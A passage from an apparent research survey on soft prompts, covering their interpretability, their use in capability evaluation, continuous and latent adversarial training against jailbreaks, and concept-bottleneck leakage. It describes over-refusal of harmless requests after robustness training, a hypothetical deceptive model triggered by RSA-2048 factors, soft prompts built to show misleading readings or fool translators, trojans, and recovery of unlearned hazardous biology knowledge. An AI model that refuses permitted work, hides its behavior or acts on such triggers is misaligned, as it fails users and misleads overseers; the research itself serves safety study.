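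Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warn that comparing the two directly may be misleading. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, add that a model sees only token embeddings during its original training, so it never learns how to treat the points in between. Its behavior may change abruptly from one of these points to the next.

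### Prompts that read as any text

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that keeping a soft prompt close to real words doesn't make those words a trustworthy description of what the prompt does. Its hypothesis is that for any task and any text, however irrelevant, some soft prompt has that text as its nearest tokens and performs the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length.

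To find such prompts, they added a distance term to the training loss:

ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − e‖² / L.

Here p is the soft prompt, ℓ(p) is its loss on the task, e holds the embeddings of the chosen text, and L is the number of tokens. A larger γ pulls the prompt closer to the text. Most experiments used γ = 0.01.

The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and the five tasks all involved classifying text. Khashabi and colleagues chose 62 unrelated texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. For each combination of task and text, they also trained a prompt of the same length without the distance term. These are the averages over all the texts and three random seeds:

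| Task | Accuracy without the distance term | Accuracy with it | Word overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two ratings (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, five ratings (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

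An overlap of 94 percent usually means that one word differs. The distance term lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percent of its original value on every task. One prompt for rating movie reviews read, word for word, as a line of code that keeps a number within limits. Its accuracy was 50.5 percent, about average for that task.

Khashabi and colleagues then wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained prompts to read as those descriptions. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percent on average, compared with about 1.4 percent for the irrelevant texts, so being close to a correct description did not help.

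The effect depends on prompt length. With only four tokens, the prompts couldn't both stay close to the chosen text and perform the task, and the overlap was below 60 percent. With 14 tokens or more, the overlap was nearly complete and accuracy barely fell. The hypothesis covers prompts of every length, so the evidence doesn't fully support it. The mismatch was also easier to produce in larger models. On SST-2, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2 percent in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

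### Why the reading isn't unique

If the closest other token is at distance d from a token's embedding, every vector within d/2 of that embedding is read as that token. GPT-2 Large uses 1,280 numbers per vector, so a 14-token prompt has 17,920 numbers that can all shift slightly without changing the text it is read as. The prompt enters before the first layer, and Khashabi and colleagues suggest that the many layers after it can turn small shifts into large differences in behavior.

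Prompts for five different tasks can all round to the same text, so nobody can tell those prompts apart by their nearest words. Prompts for a single task can also round to 62 different texts. This is a more serious problem than a loss of accuracy after rounding. If rounding only lowered accuracy, the nearest words could still be a rough version of the right instruction, and a better rounding rule might improve them.

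Khashabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The company shows its customers a harmless reading of the prompt, but the prompt discriminates against a minority group. The customers might not notice if their own tests don't include that group.

The distance term forced the prompts to match the chosen words, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training leads to misleading words. Some of the words that didn't match were informative. One prompt for the five-rating task ended with "terrible sheep" instead of the intended "passive sheep", and "terrible" is the usual label for the lowest rating. That prompt was 53.6 percent accurate, compared with 51.2 percent for one that matched the whole sentence. Nearest words can therefore carry information about a prompt, but a reader who doesn't know the training method can't tell when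 they do.

*Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (2024) describes each vector as a mixture of several concepts instead of a single word, and reports performance comparable to that of the original prompts. It also proves that such a mixture always exists, but the proof applies equally to a prompt of random numbers, so it isn't evidence that the concepts are the right ones. With more concept vectors than dimensions, infinitely many mixtures usually give the same prompt, so the reading still isn't unique.

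### How much does rounding cost?

The experiments in *Prompt Waywardness* measured how well trained soft prompts worked, but not how well the text worked after each prompt was rounded to its nearest tokens. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless cites *Prompt Waywardness* for the claim that rounding a trained soft prompt makes it much worse.

Patel and colleagues state that rounding the soft prompt to its nearest tokens loses the whole improvement, although they give no score for the rounded version. Their soft prompts for T5-small reached 62 percent accuracy on BoolQ, compared with 38 percent without a prompt. About 62 percent of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model would score 62 percent if it always output "yes" and 38 percent if it always output "no". The soft prompt may only have switched the default answer, so this is a weak test of how much meaning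 rounding destroys.

By contrast, the object-detection study, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, reports that replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch kept most of the improvement. This is hard to explain for text tokens, because the prompts started from a space, chosen because it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. If the nearest token was still a space after training, the replacement should have removed the improvement. The scores also varied by 20 to 28 percent between random seeds. These results don't establish how much of the improvement rounding usually removes, which probably depends on how far training moves the vectors.

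### Searching with real words

Wen and colleagues avoid rounding at the end by rounding throughout. Their method, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt in the background and repeats three steps:

1. Replace each soft vector with its nearest token embedding.
2. Run the model on those real tokens and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Apply that gradient to the soft vectors, not to the tokens.

This is a form of straight-through estimator. Earlier methods also moved to the nearest tokens after every step, but then discarded the soft vectors, so small steps could have no effect. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step moves 0.1 from the current point toward 1. Starting at 0, the earlier methods would return to 0 after every step. PEZ keeps the soft vector, which reaches 0.6 after six steps, so PEZ switches to the second token.

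The result is always a string of real tokens, so there is no rounding gap. Wen and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of soft prompts on GPT-2 Large:

| Task | No trained prompt | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| AGNews, two training examples per topic | 58.3% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| AGNews, four training examples per topic | 58.3% | 74.2% | 79.9% |

PEZ got 58 percent of the soft prompt's improvement on SST-2 and about three-quarters of it on AGNews. The comparison can't show whether it missed the rest because no text of that length does as well as the soft prompt (a relaxation gap) or because PEZ failed to find better text.

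Soft prompts don't always do better. Wen and colleagues also searched for short prompts that would make the image generator Stable Diffusion produce something similar to a given picture. They trained the prompts on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and then generated pictures from them. On four sets of images, the pictures from PEZ's eight-token texts had similarity scores of 0.60 to 0.71, while those from eight-vector soft prompts scored 0.41 to 0.55. Stable Diffusion and CLIP used the same text encoder, so incompatible embeddings can't explain the difference. The soft prompts probably overfitted to CLIP more than PEZ's texts did, because PEZ could use only real tokens.

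Text can also move between models with different embeddings. Text prompts found with PEZ on GPT-2 Large raised SST-2 accuracy on OPT-6.7B, a larger model, from 58.7 percent without a trained prompt to 72.4 percent. A soft prompt from GPT-2 Large can't be used on OPT-6.7B because its vectors have the wrong length.

Real tokens don't have to form readable text. For a picture of a campfire under the stars, PEZ produced a prompt that mixed the words "campfire" and "milkyway" with meaningless fragments. Its prompts for language tasks were also mostly incoherent, even with a penalty for unlikely text.

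### Is there a trade-off between performance and readability?

Patel and colleagues call a soft prompt faithful if its nearest text captures what the prompt does, and scrutable if a person can understand that text. A text from PEZ is perfectly faithful because it is the prompt itself, but it may not be scrutable. A prompt from the waywardness experiments can be perfectly scrutable without describing the task. Patel and colleagues propose the distance between a soft prompt and its nearest tokens as one measure of faithfulness, but these experiments rule it out because the wayward prompts were deliberately close to their texts.

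To measure scrutability, they use perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text easy to predict. They then trained prompts for SST-2 with RLPrompt, a method that searches over real tokens by reinforcement learning, and varied how much the reward depended on accuracy and on low perplexity:

| Reward | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Example | Accuracy, 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" | 78% |
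| Accuracy, with a small weight on perplexity | 71% | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" | 69% |
| Perplexity only | 50% | "Site Style Set Style :" | 50% |

Patel and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. The last row can't support that, because a search that isn't rewarded for accuracy shouldn't be expected to do better than guessing. In the middle row, accuracy is about ten points lower, but the prompt is no more readable. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity was a poor proxy for readability. A search can lower perplexity by repeating a word, and one of the 15-token prompts was little more than "Info" over and over.

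The experiment shows a trade-off between accuracy and perplexity in a very small model. On a second task, rewriting reviews in a different style, the penalty reduced the overall score by only about 10 percent, and individual words became easier to understand. A real trade-off may still exist, because a soft prompt can use vectors that don't correspond to any text. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds that such vectors can make very effective prompts. It is still unknown how much performance is lost by requiring a prompt to be readable.

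### Asking the model what the prompt means

The best reply to the waywardness result is that nearest words were the wrong thing to look at, because they are found for each vector separately, without regard to what the model does with it. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) uses the model's internal activations instead. Its method, InSPEcT, runs the model on the soft prompt and saves the activations at one layer. It then starts a second run on a text that lists descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by a row of placeholders. InSPEcT copies the saved activations into the placeholders, and the model continues the text, ideally with a description of the soft prompt's task.

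Ramati and colleagues tested this on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They measured how many of the correct category names appeared in each description and how many words it shared with reference descriptions. The best descriptions were good, such as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral" for SST-2. Prompts that performed their task better generally had more accurate descriptions. The results omit TREC because its prompts and descriptions were both poor.

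A prompt that classifies reviews has to make the model output "positive" or "negative", though, so finding those words in the activations shows little about how the model tells the two kinds of review apart. A missing category name can also mislead. On SST-5, many descriptions mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". The prompts they described did confuse "great" with "good", but still labeled 55 percent of the "great" reviews correctly.

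A test on biased prompts is more informative. In the SNLI dataset, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and some words are misleadingly associated with certain answers. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI, saved them at several stages of training, and asked what features the prompts used. When a biased word appeared in the reply, the model tended to overpredict the answer associated with that word. When no such word appeared, there was no bias on average. The description therefore revealed something about the prompt that the task's name wouldn't. The reported p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ probably overstates the evidence, because it treats repeated measurements of the same ten prompts as independent. Ramati and colleagues also didn't test whether editing a description and changing the prompt to match would alter the model's behavior.

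*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests a way to turn a soft prompt into text. With the soft prompt in place, the model describes the objects in the training images, and a summary of those descriptions becomes a text prompt. The text prompts scored 12.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 14.7 for the soft prompts. As a control, the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the text's performance came from asking the model to describe the images. The soft prompt improved the text on ten datasets and made it worse on the other ten.

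### Training a translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found InSPEcT very sensitive to the choice of layers. Most of the 1,024 possible layer pairs in their 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced nonsense. The pair that worked best on one group of classification tasks recovered none of the category names on new tasks of the same kind.

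They instead trained a translator, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe a soft prompt's task from its 20 vectors. For training data, they made soft prompts for thousands of tasks and paired each with a description of its task. They trained one translator on about 4,950 artificial classification tasks, each with five related categories. On about 550 other tasks of the same kind, it recovered 80 percent of the category names. It worked even for some prompts that performed badly. One prompt was only 41 percent accurate at telling apart "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow", but the translator recovered all five names.

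A second translator learned from 539 varied language tasks, including summarization and question writing. To test whether its descriptions were informative, Kongsomjit and colleagues used them as prompts on 96 new tasks. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches the correct answer in the same order. The soft prompts scored about 0.70. The translations scored 0.22, or 32 percent of the soft prompts' score, while InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13 percent. The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, a different company's model, so they weren't just strings that happened to affect Llama.

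To get the 32 percent figure, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten translations per prompt and kept the one that did best on the task's training examples. A single translation scored 0.18, which is closer to what someone would get with the prompt but not the examples. But even a perfect description might not have scored much above 0.22, since the true descriptions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. Most of the difference between 0.22 and 0.70 therefore seems to come from things the soft prompt conveys that a description of the task leaves out, such as the exact form of the answers.

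The translator's mistakes can be hard to spot because nothing in their wording distinguishes them from correct descriptions. For SST-5, a set of movie reviews, it produced fluent instructions to label each sentence as "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO". For Subj, it produced the right categories but described the texts as reviews of food sold on Amazon.

The training data also limits what the translator can learn. Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that the target descriptions contain only the task, so the translator learns what the task is but not how the prompt solves it. Suppose one prompt ranks job applicants by experience and another ranks them by ethnicity. If both came from data labeled "rank these applicants", training would reward the translator for describing them identically. Khashabi and colleagues warned about this same failure, and it could occur even if nobody intended to hide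 anything.

An attacker could also train a soft prompt to deceive a translator. Khashabi and colleagues made prompts misleading by adding one term to the loss. Gradients can pass through a translator as they do through the model, so an attacker could add a term that lowers the loss when the translator outputs a harmless description. Neither Ramati and colleagues nor Kongsomjit and colleagues report a test like this, so it isn't clear whether their methods are harder to fool than reading a prompt by its nearest words.

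### Training the prompt inside a sentence

A soft prompt may be easier to describe if it is trained to act as a word in a phrase. The paper *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* trained prompts of four vectors to have the same effect as a known instruction, such as "Be concise." One version was placed before the user's message, as usual, and the other filled the gap in phrases such as "Be ___" and "You should ___". Both closely reproduced the instruction's effect, removing 97 and 99 percent of the difference in the model's predictions.

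When asked what the first version meant, the model gave answers like "Rewrite." When asked about the second version, it answered "Be concise." A pair of prompts for replying in Spanish showed the same pattern. When asked about the usual version, the model answered in Spanish but never named the instruction. It described the other version as "Please respond in Spanish."

A comparison of internal features only partly supports this. In a middle layer, the instruction "Be concise." activated 532 features of a sparse autoencoder. The usual soft prompt shared 5 of them. The version trained inside phrases shared 36, including some for brevity, but still lacked more than 90 percent of the instruction's features.

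Both of these prompts imitated a short instruction, so a faithful text was certain to exist. The third experiment used a behavior that didn't come from text: the researchers made the model write dramatic literary prose by changing its activations directly, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The usual prompt removed 76 percent of the difference and the one trained inside phrases removed 66 percent, so the more readable version imitated the behavior less well. The model's descriptions of it included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which fits the style, and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", a name the model seems to have made up.

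## Does a model's behavior on soft inputs predict its behavior on text?

Soft inputs are sequences of vectors fed to a model in place of token embeddings. Developers use them, even when nobody can read them, to test whether a model could do something harmful and to train it to refuse. Most users can only type text, so both uses depend on how well a model's behavior on soft inputs predicts its behavior on text.

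### What a failed search rules out

Every text is also a soft input, so the one-way bound between relaxed and discrete losses applies here too. If no soft input in a region of the embedding space produces a behavior, no text in that region does either, but finding a soft input that produces the behavior doesn't establish whether any text does.

The region may contain very little text, though. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let each token's embedding move by 5 to 10 percent of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length r with a cosine similarity of c are r√(2(1 − c)) apart, so they are within 0.1r of each other only if c is at least 0.995. Embeddings at right angles are 1.41r apart. For most prompts, then, the only text in the region is the prompt itself. A rephrased prompt usually lies outside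 it, and a prompt with an extra word always does because it is a longer sequence, so even a perfect search of the region would not establish how the model behaves on those texts.

An unrestricted soft prompt of 20 vectors can match the embeddings of any 20-token text in the same position. But gradient descent may miss a soft prompt that works, so a failed search doesn't show that none exists.

### Prompt length as a measure of ability

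Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes to measure how far a model is from a behavior by the number of trained vectors it needs. If L(M, D, n) is the loss of model M on data D with a trained prompt of n vectors, the "conditional distance" to a target loss T is

C(M, D, T) = min{n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T}.

When there is no obvious target, Nordby looks for saturation, the soft prompt length at which adding another vector no longer meaningfully improves the loss. An evaluator can report the length needed to reach a target or saturation without publishing text that somebody could misuse. The soft prompt itself works only for people who can feed vectors to the model.

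Nordby tested small language models from the Pythia family. The chess results below are for a model with 160 million weights, and the others are for one with 410 million:

| Task | Loss with no prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict text from the training data | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
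| Repeat a nine-token phrase | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path on a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The first row is a check for hidden ability. If a soft prompt had made the model much better at the task it was trained on, the model might have been performing below its ability, but no prompt helped. The second row shows a behavior that is very close. The last row shows one that is far away, since the chess loss kept falling up to 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91.

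The pathfinding prompt did worse with 64 vectors than with 16, probably because training ended too soon. Nordby had limited computing power and couldn't train most of the prompts to convergence. Incomplete training makes a behavior look harder to elicit than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Differences in vector size also complicate comparisons between models. Each vector has 1,024 numbers in the 410-million-weight model but only 512 in the smallest one, which may partly explain why the larger model needs fewer vectors.

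### Does a long prompt reveal an ability or install one?

Nordby prefers soft prompts to fine-tuning because changing the weights could add an ability that the original model lacked. But the trained vectors in a soft prompt can add information too. The chess prompts depended on the players' ratings, so Nordby trained a small network to produce each vector. For the longest prompt on the 160-million-parameter model, these networks had about 100 million parameters in total and were trained on 28 million tokens. Even the best-scoring model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suggests that the models had little hidden chess ability, only scattered mechanisms that a prompt could repurpose to imitate the format of the moves. If so, the long prompt largely supplied something new.

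A short soft prompt is easier to interpret if it only teaches the model the answer format. Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, gives the example of a model that knows Germany's capital but gets no credit because it answers "It is Berlin" instead of using the required format. Erkan proposes freezing the model and training ten vectors to teach it the format. If the model then correctly answers factual questions that weren't used to train the vectors, the facts almost certainly came from its weights. New questions are less informative about a skill such as chess, because a prompt that taught the skill would also help the model answer them.

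Nordby also used soft prompts to try to undo fine-tuning. A chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text than the original, with a loss of 2.334 compared with 2.310. Giving both models 64-vector soft prompts shrank the difference from about 0.024 to 0.009. The original model was known to have this ability, so this is better evidence that soft prompts can recover an ability.

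In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, on models altered to remove an ability. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover it with text inputs, perturbed embeddings or activations, and fine-tuning. The original model answered 70 percent of the test questions correctly. Unlearning lowered this to between 24 and 32 percent, and the best text inputs raised it to at most 39 percent. The best change to activations or weights raised it to between 57 and 71 percent for seven of the eight methods. Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, but so little training is unlikely to have taught the subject from scratch.

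Perturbed embeddings' success correlated with that of text inputs, but only fine-tuning generally did better than the best of the five text methods. A complete search over soft inputs would do at least as well as any text it covers, so the soft searches must have missed solutions or covered the wrong region. These results cast doubt on Nordby's argument that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its features from soft prompts. A prompt can change only the input, whereas gradients may reach every weight during training.

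Fine-tuning results don't logically bound what text prompts can elicit, because a fine-tuned model is a different model and text isn't a special case of a weight change. Che and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a cautious estimate because it worked in their experiments. For a developer who fears a hidden ability, a failed fine-tuning attempt is more reassuring than a failed soft prompt. A successful fine-tuning attempt shows that somebody with access to the weights could recover the ability, but not that a user could do so with text.

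### Relaxed adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves and trains the model to behave well on them. Paul Christiano proposed making the search easier by letting the adversary produce a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation, instead of a complete input. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

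To show why this could matter, Hubinger uses Christiano's example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have factored. The model can easily check the factors. An adversary can't produce them, but it can describe the situation as "an input that contains the factors" and ask what the model would do. Hubinger multiplies the probability that such a situation arises after deployment by the probability that the model then misbehaves, and penalizes the model for the result.

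Christiano set two conditions for a good relaxation. It must remain feasible for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to find a pseudo-input that causes bad behavior easily if any exist. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "a situation in which the model wants to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them. The second makes a failed search evidence that no such pseudo-input exists.

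Later methods replaced descriptions with vectors. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's activations instead of its input. Suppose a model stores the result of the RSA-2048 check along one direction in its activations. An adversary could push the activations along that direction without knowing the factors. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) used this approach to remove trojans (behaviors that a hidden trigger sets off) without examples of the trigger. But the adversary may create activations that no text would produce, and training on those could make a model worse for no benefit.

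Casper and colleagues' adversary tried to move the model away from good behavior in general, while the adversary in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) aimed for a specific harmful answer and perturbed four layers at once. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with six kinds of attack designed to get past its refusals. The average success rate was about 20 percent for the original model, 6 percent after ordinary refusal training, and 2 percent when they added perturbations of both embeddings and activations. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. The attack success rates may be too high, because they found that their automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

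On Llama-2, their method used over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, which trains on optimized text, and matched or beat it on all but one measure. Its robustness therefore carried over to text not included in training.

### Does embedding-space training protect against text?

Xhonneux and colleagues studied this question using perturbations of the embeddings alone. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), finds a small perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Finding one soft example takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes for one text example. The soft methods used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2 over a whole training run.

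The resulting models were more robust to text attacks. On the Zephyr model, requests rewritten by another language model succeeded 10 percent of the time after CAT and 40 percent after R2D2. Such attacks still often worked on two other models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues ran a related version of the training without perturbations. It didn't improve robustness, so the improvement came from the soft examples, even though their region contains almost no other text.

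The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss on soft attacks and its loss on optimized text, and suggests that soft attacks could replace the text test, which takes more compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 fits that correlation only if there were four data points, and all of them came from versions of one small model, Gemma. This is weak evidence that the relationship would hold for other models or for rewritten requests.

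Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that learns a linear relationship from examples in its prompt. Their upper bound on its error under attack contains the factor

Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where ε is the size of the perturbations in training and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound. But doubling every embedding has the same effect on this factor as halving ε, and training can change the embeddings. The inputs are also random continuous vectors, so the theorem shows how perturbations in one continuous space can protect another. It is only an analogy for text.

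Fu and Wang also trained six real models with CAT. The attack figures below are averages over their six kinds of text attack. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Answers preferred before | Answers preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 8% | 77% | 37% |
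| Mistral-7B | 60% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 12% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 2% | 86% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 12% | 91% | 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 22% | 6% | 64% | 42% |

Attacks succeeded less often on every model, but the answers also got worse, sometimes drastically. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so some of the improvement may come from models refusing requests indiscriminately. Fu and Wang's own method adds a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. It recovered much of the lost quality on Vicuna, but on Llama-3.1 it reduced the share of preferred answers further, from 46 to 30 percent.

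### Mixing soft and text examples

Average success rates can hide failures if different attacks work on different requests. *MixAT* (2025) therefore counts a harmful request as a failure if any one of several attacks succeeds. It compares CAT, training on rewritten requests alone, and a mixed method that starts from rewritten requests and perturbs their embeddings. These are the shares of 40 harmful requests on which at least one attack worked:

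| Model | No extra training | Soft examples only (CAT) | Rewritten text only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Soft training protected models better against some text attacks than others. After CAT, attacks that add optimized tokens succeeded on 5 to 12.5 percent of requests, but one method of rewriting the request succeeded on 55 to 72.5 percent. Fu and Wang found success rates of 4 to 15 percent for the same rewriting method, so the result also depends on how researchers train and test the model.

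Mixed training probably helps because it searches for soft examples close to rewritten requests, whereas CAT searches close to the plain request. When the researchers instead alternated between soft examples and rewritten text without combining them, at least one attack worked on 22.5 percent of requests for Zephyr and 37.5 percent for Llama3. Those results are worse than the mixed method's, but the differences are only three and five requests out of 40.

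Training Zephyr cost about $11 with the mixed method (300 steps) and $20 with CAT (760 steps), though each mixed step took about 50 percent longer. Adding a small share of optimized text reduced failures on Zephyr from 15 to 7.5 percent but raised the cost to about $80.

Models trained with the mixed method still refused many harmless requests. On a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original models complied with at least 98 percent. After mixed training, Zephyr complied with 74 percent and the other three models with 40 to 47 percent.

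## What can a fractional solution tell a researcher?

Most of the methods described so far round fractional values to 0 or 1 and discard the originals. But a value that stops at 0.4 is evidence that something in the model, the data or the training kept it away from 0 and 1. Several causes can produce the same value, and a researcher should draw different conclusions from each.

### Four causes of the same mask value

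In each of these toy models, a trained mask gives a component the value 0.4. The loss is the squared error, and the target output is 1 unless the table lists a different value.

| Cause | Toy model | Loss at 0.4 | Loss at 0, rest retrained | Loss at 1, rest retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped early | One component contributes 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Two components are interchangeable | Each contributes 1; their values are 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
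| The component helps only at reduced strength | One component contributes 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| The component does two jobs | It contributes 1 to every input, but the output should be 1 on 40% of inputs and 0 on the others | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last two columns come from a test that fixes the value at 0 and then at 1, retraining the rest of the mask each time. If training stopped early, one of these settings has a lower loss than the current value. Longer training might also reveal this, but a gate with almost no gradient can appear to have converged when it hasn't.

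If two components are interchangeable, closing the first or opening it fully gives the same loss as leaving it partly open, provided the second is retrained each time. If the second stayed at 0.6, the loss would rise to 0.16 when the first closes and to 0.36 when it opens fully, which looks like the reduced-strength case. A component that doesn't matter at all also gives equal losses at both ends, and many undecided edges in circuit masks may be like this. Closing both components together separates these two explanations, because the loss rises to 1 only if one of the components was needed.

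The last two causes both give higher losses at 0 and at 1 than at the fractional value. To tell them apart, a researcher can train separate masks on different groups of inputs. A component that helps only at reduced strength gets a mask value of 0.4 in every group, while one that does two jobs gets 1 in one group and 0 in another. The second result means the component is too coarse a unit to keep or remove whole, so the researcher should split it.

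The right grouping may be hard to guess. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) noticed that some of the units they had extracted from a language model took part in two unrelated computations, one when the unit's input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. So one option is to group by the sign of the input.

These tests are slow. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes per run on GPT-2 Small. At that rate, testing 100 edges in both positions would take about 150 hours, although starting from the trained mask should shorten the runs. The retraining can also get stuck, and in a real model several causes may act at once.

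A fifth possible cause is that the mask value carries information about the input to the rest of the model. This can happen only when the value is computed from the input, because a value that is the same for every input carries no information about any particular input.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions in two stages. One network estimates named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and a second network predicts the label, such as the species, from those concepts. A soft model passes the concept probabilities to the second network, while a hard model passes only 0s and 1s. The design is meant to let people explain a prediction by its concepts and improve it by correcting any wrong concepts.

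Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that the probabilities can carry information unrelated to the concepts. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the model should be right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

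They had trained the concept network first, without the odd-even labels, so training can't have rewarded it for encoding them. Their explanation is that a concept probability depends on an image's distance from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", which varies by digit. Since the network never saw a 4 or a 5, its probabilities were presumably all close to 0. If so, even nearly discrete values can leak information.

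In a second experiment, they used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined meaningless concepts by cutting the space of images with random planes. These are the average accuracies at telling odd from even over ten runs:

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

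A similar network reached 99 percent when it used the images directly. The differences show how much accuracy the label network loses when it has only binary values to learn from. They aren't rounding gaps, because Mahinpei and colleagues trained separate label networks for the hard concepts.

Hard concepts also did much better than guessing. Random planes happen to separate some odd digits from even ones, so the true concept values already contain some information about the label. This is consistent with the claim that hard models have no leakage by definition, because *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines leakage as information beyond what the true concepts contain. Making concepts binary removes the extra information in the probabilities, but it doesn't make the concepts meaningful.

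Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label is 1 if at least two of three independent numbers are positive, and the model has concepts for only the first two. If those two have the same sign, the label is certain. Otherwise the label depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy with binary concepts is 75 percent. A soft model whose two stages were trained together was more than 90 percent accurate, because its two concept values also encoded information about the third number.

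### A test for leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

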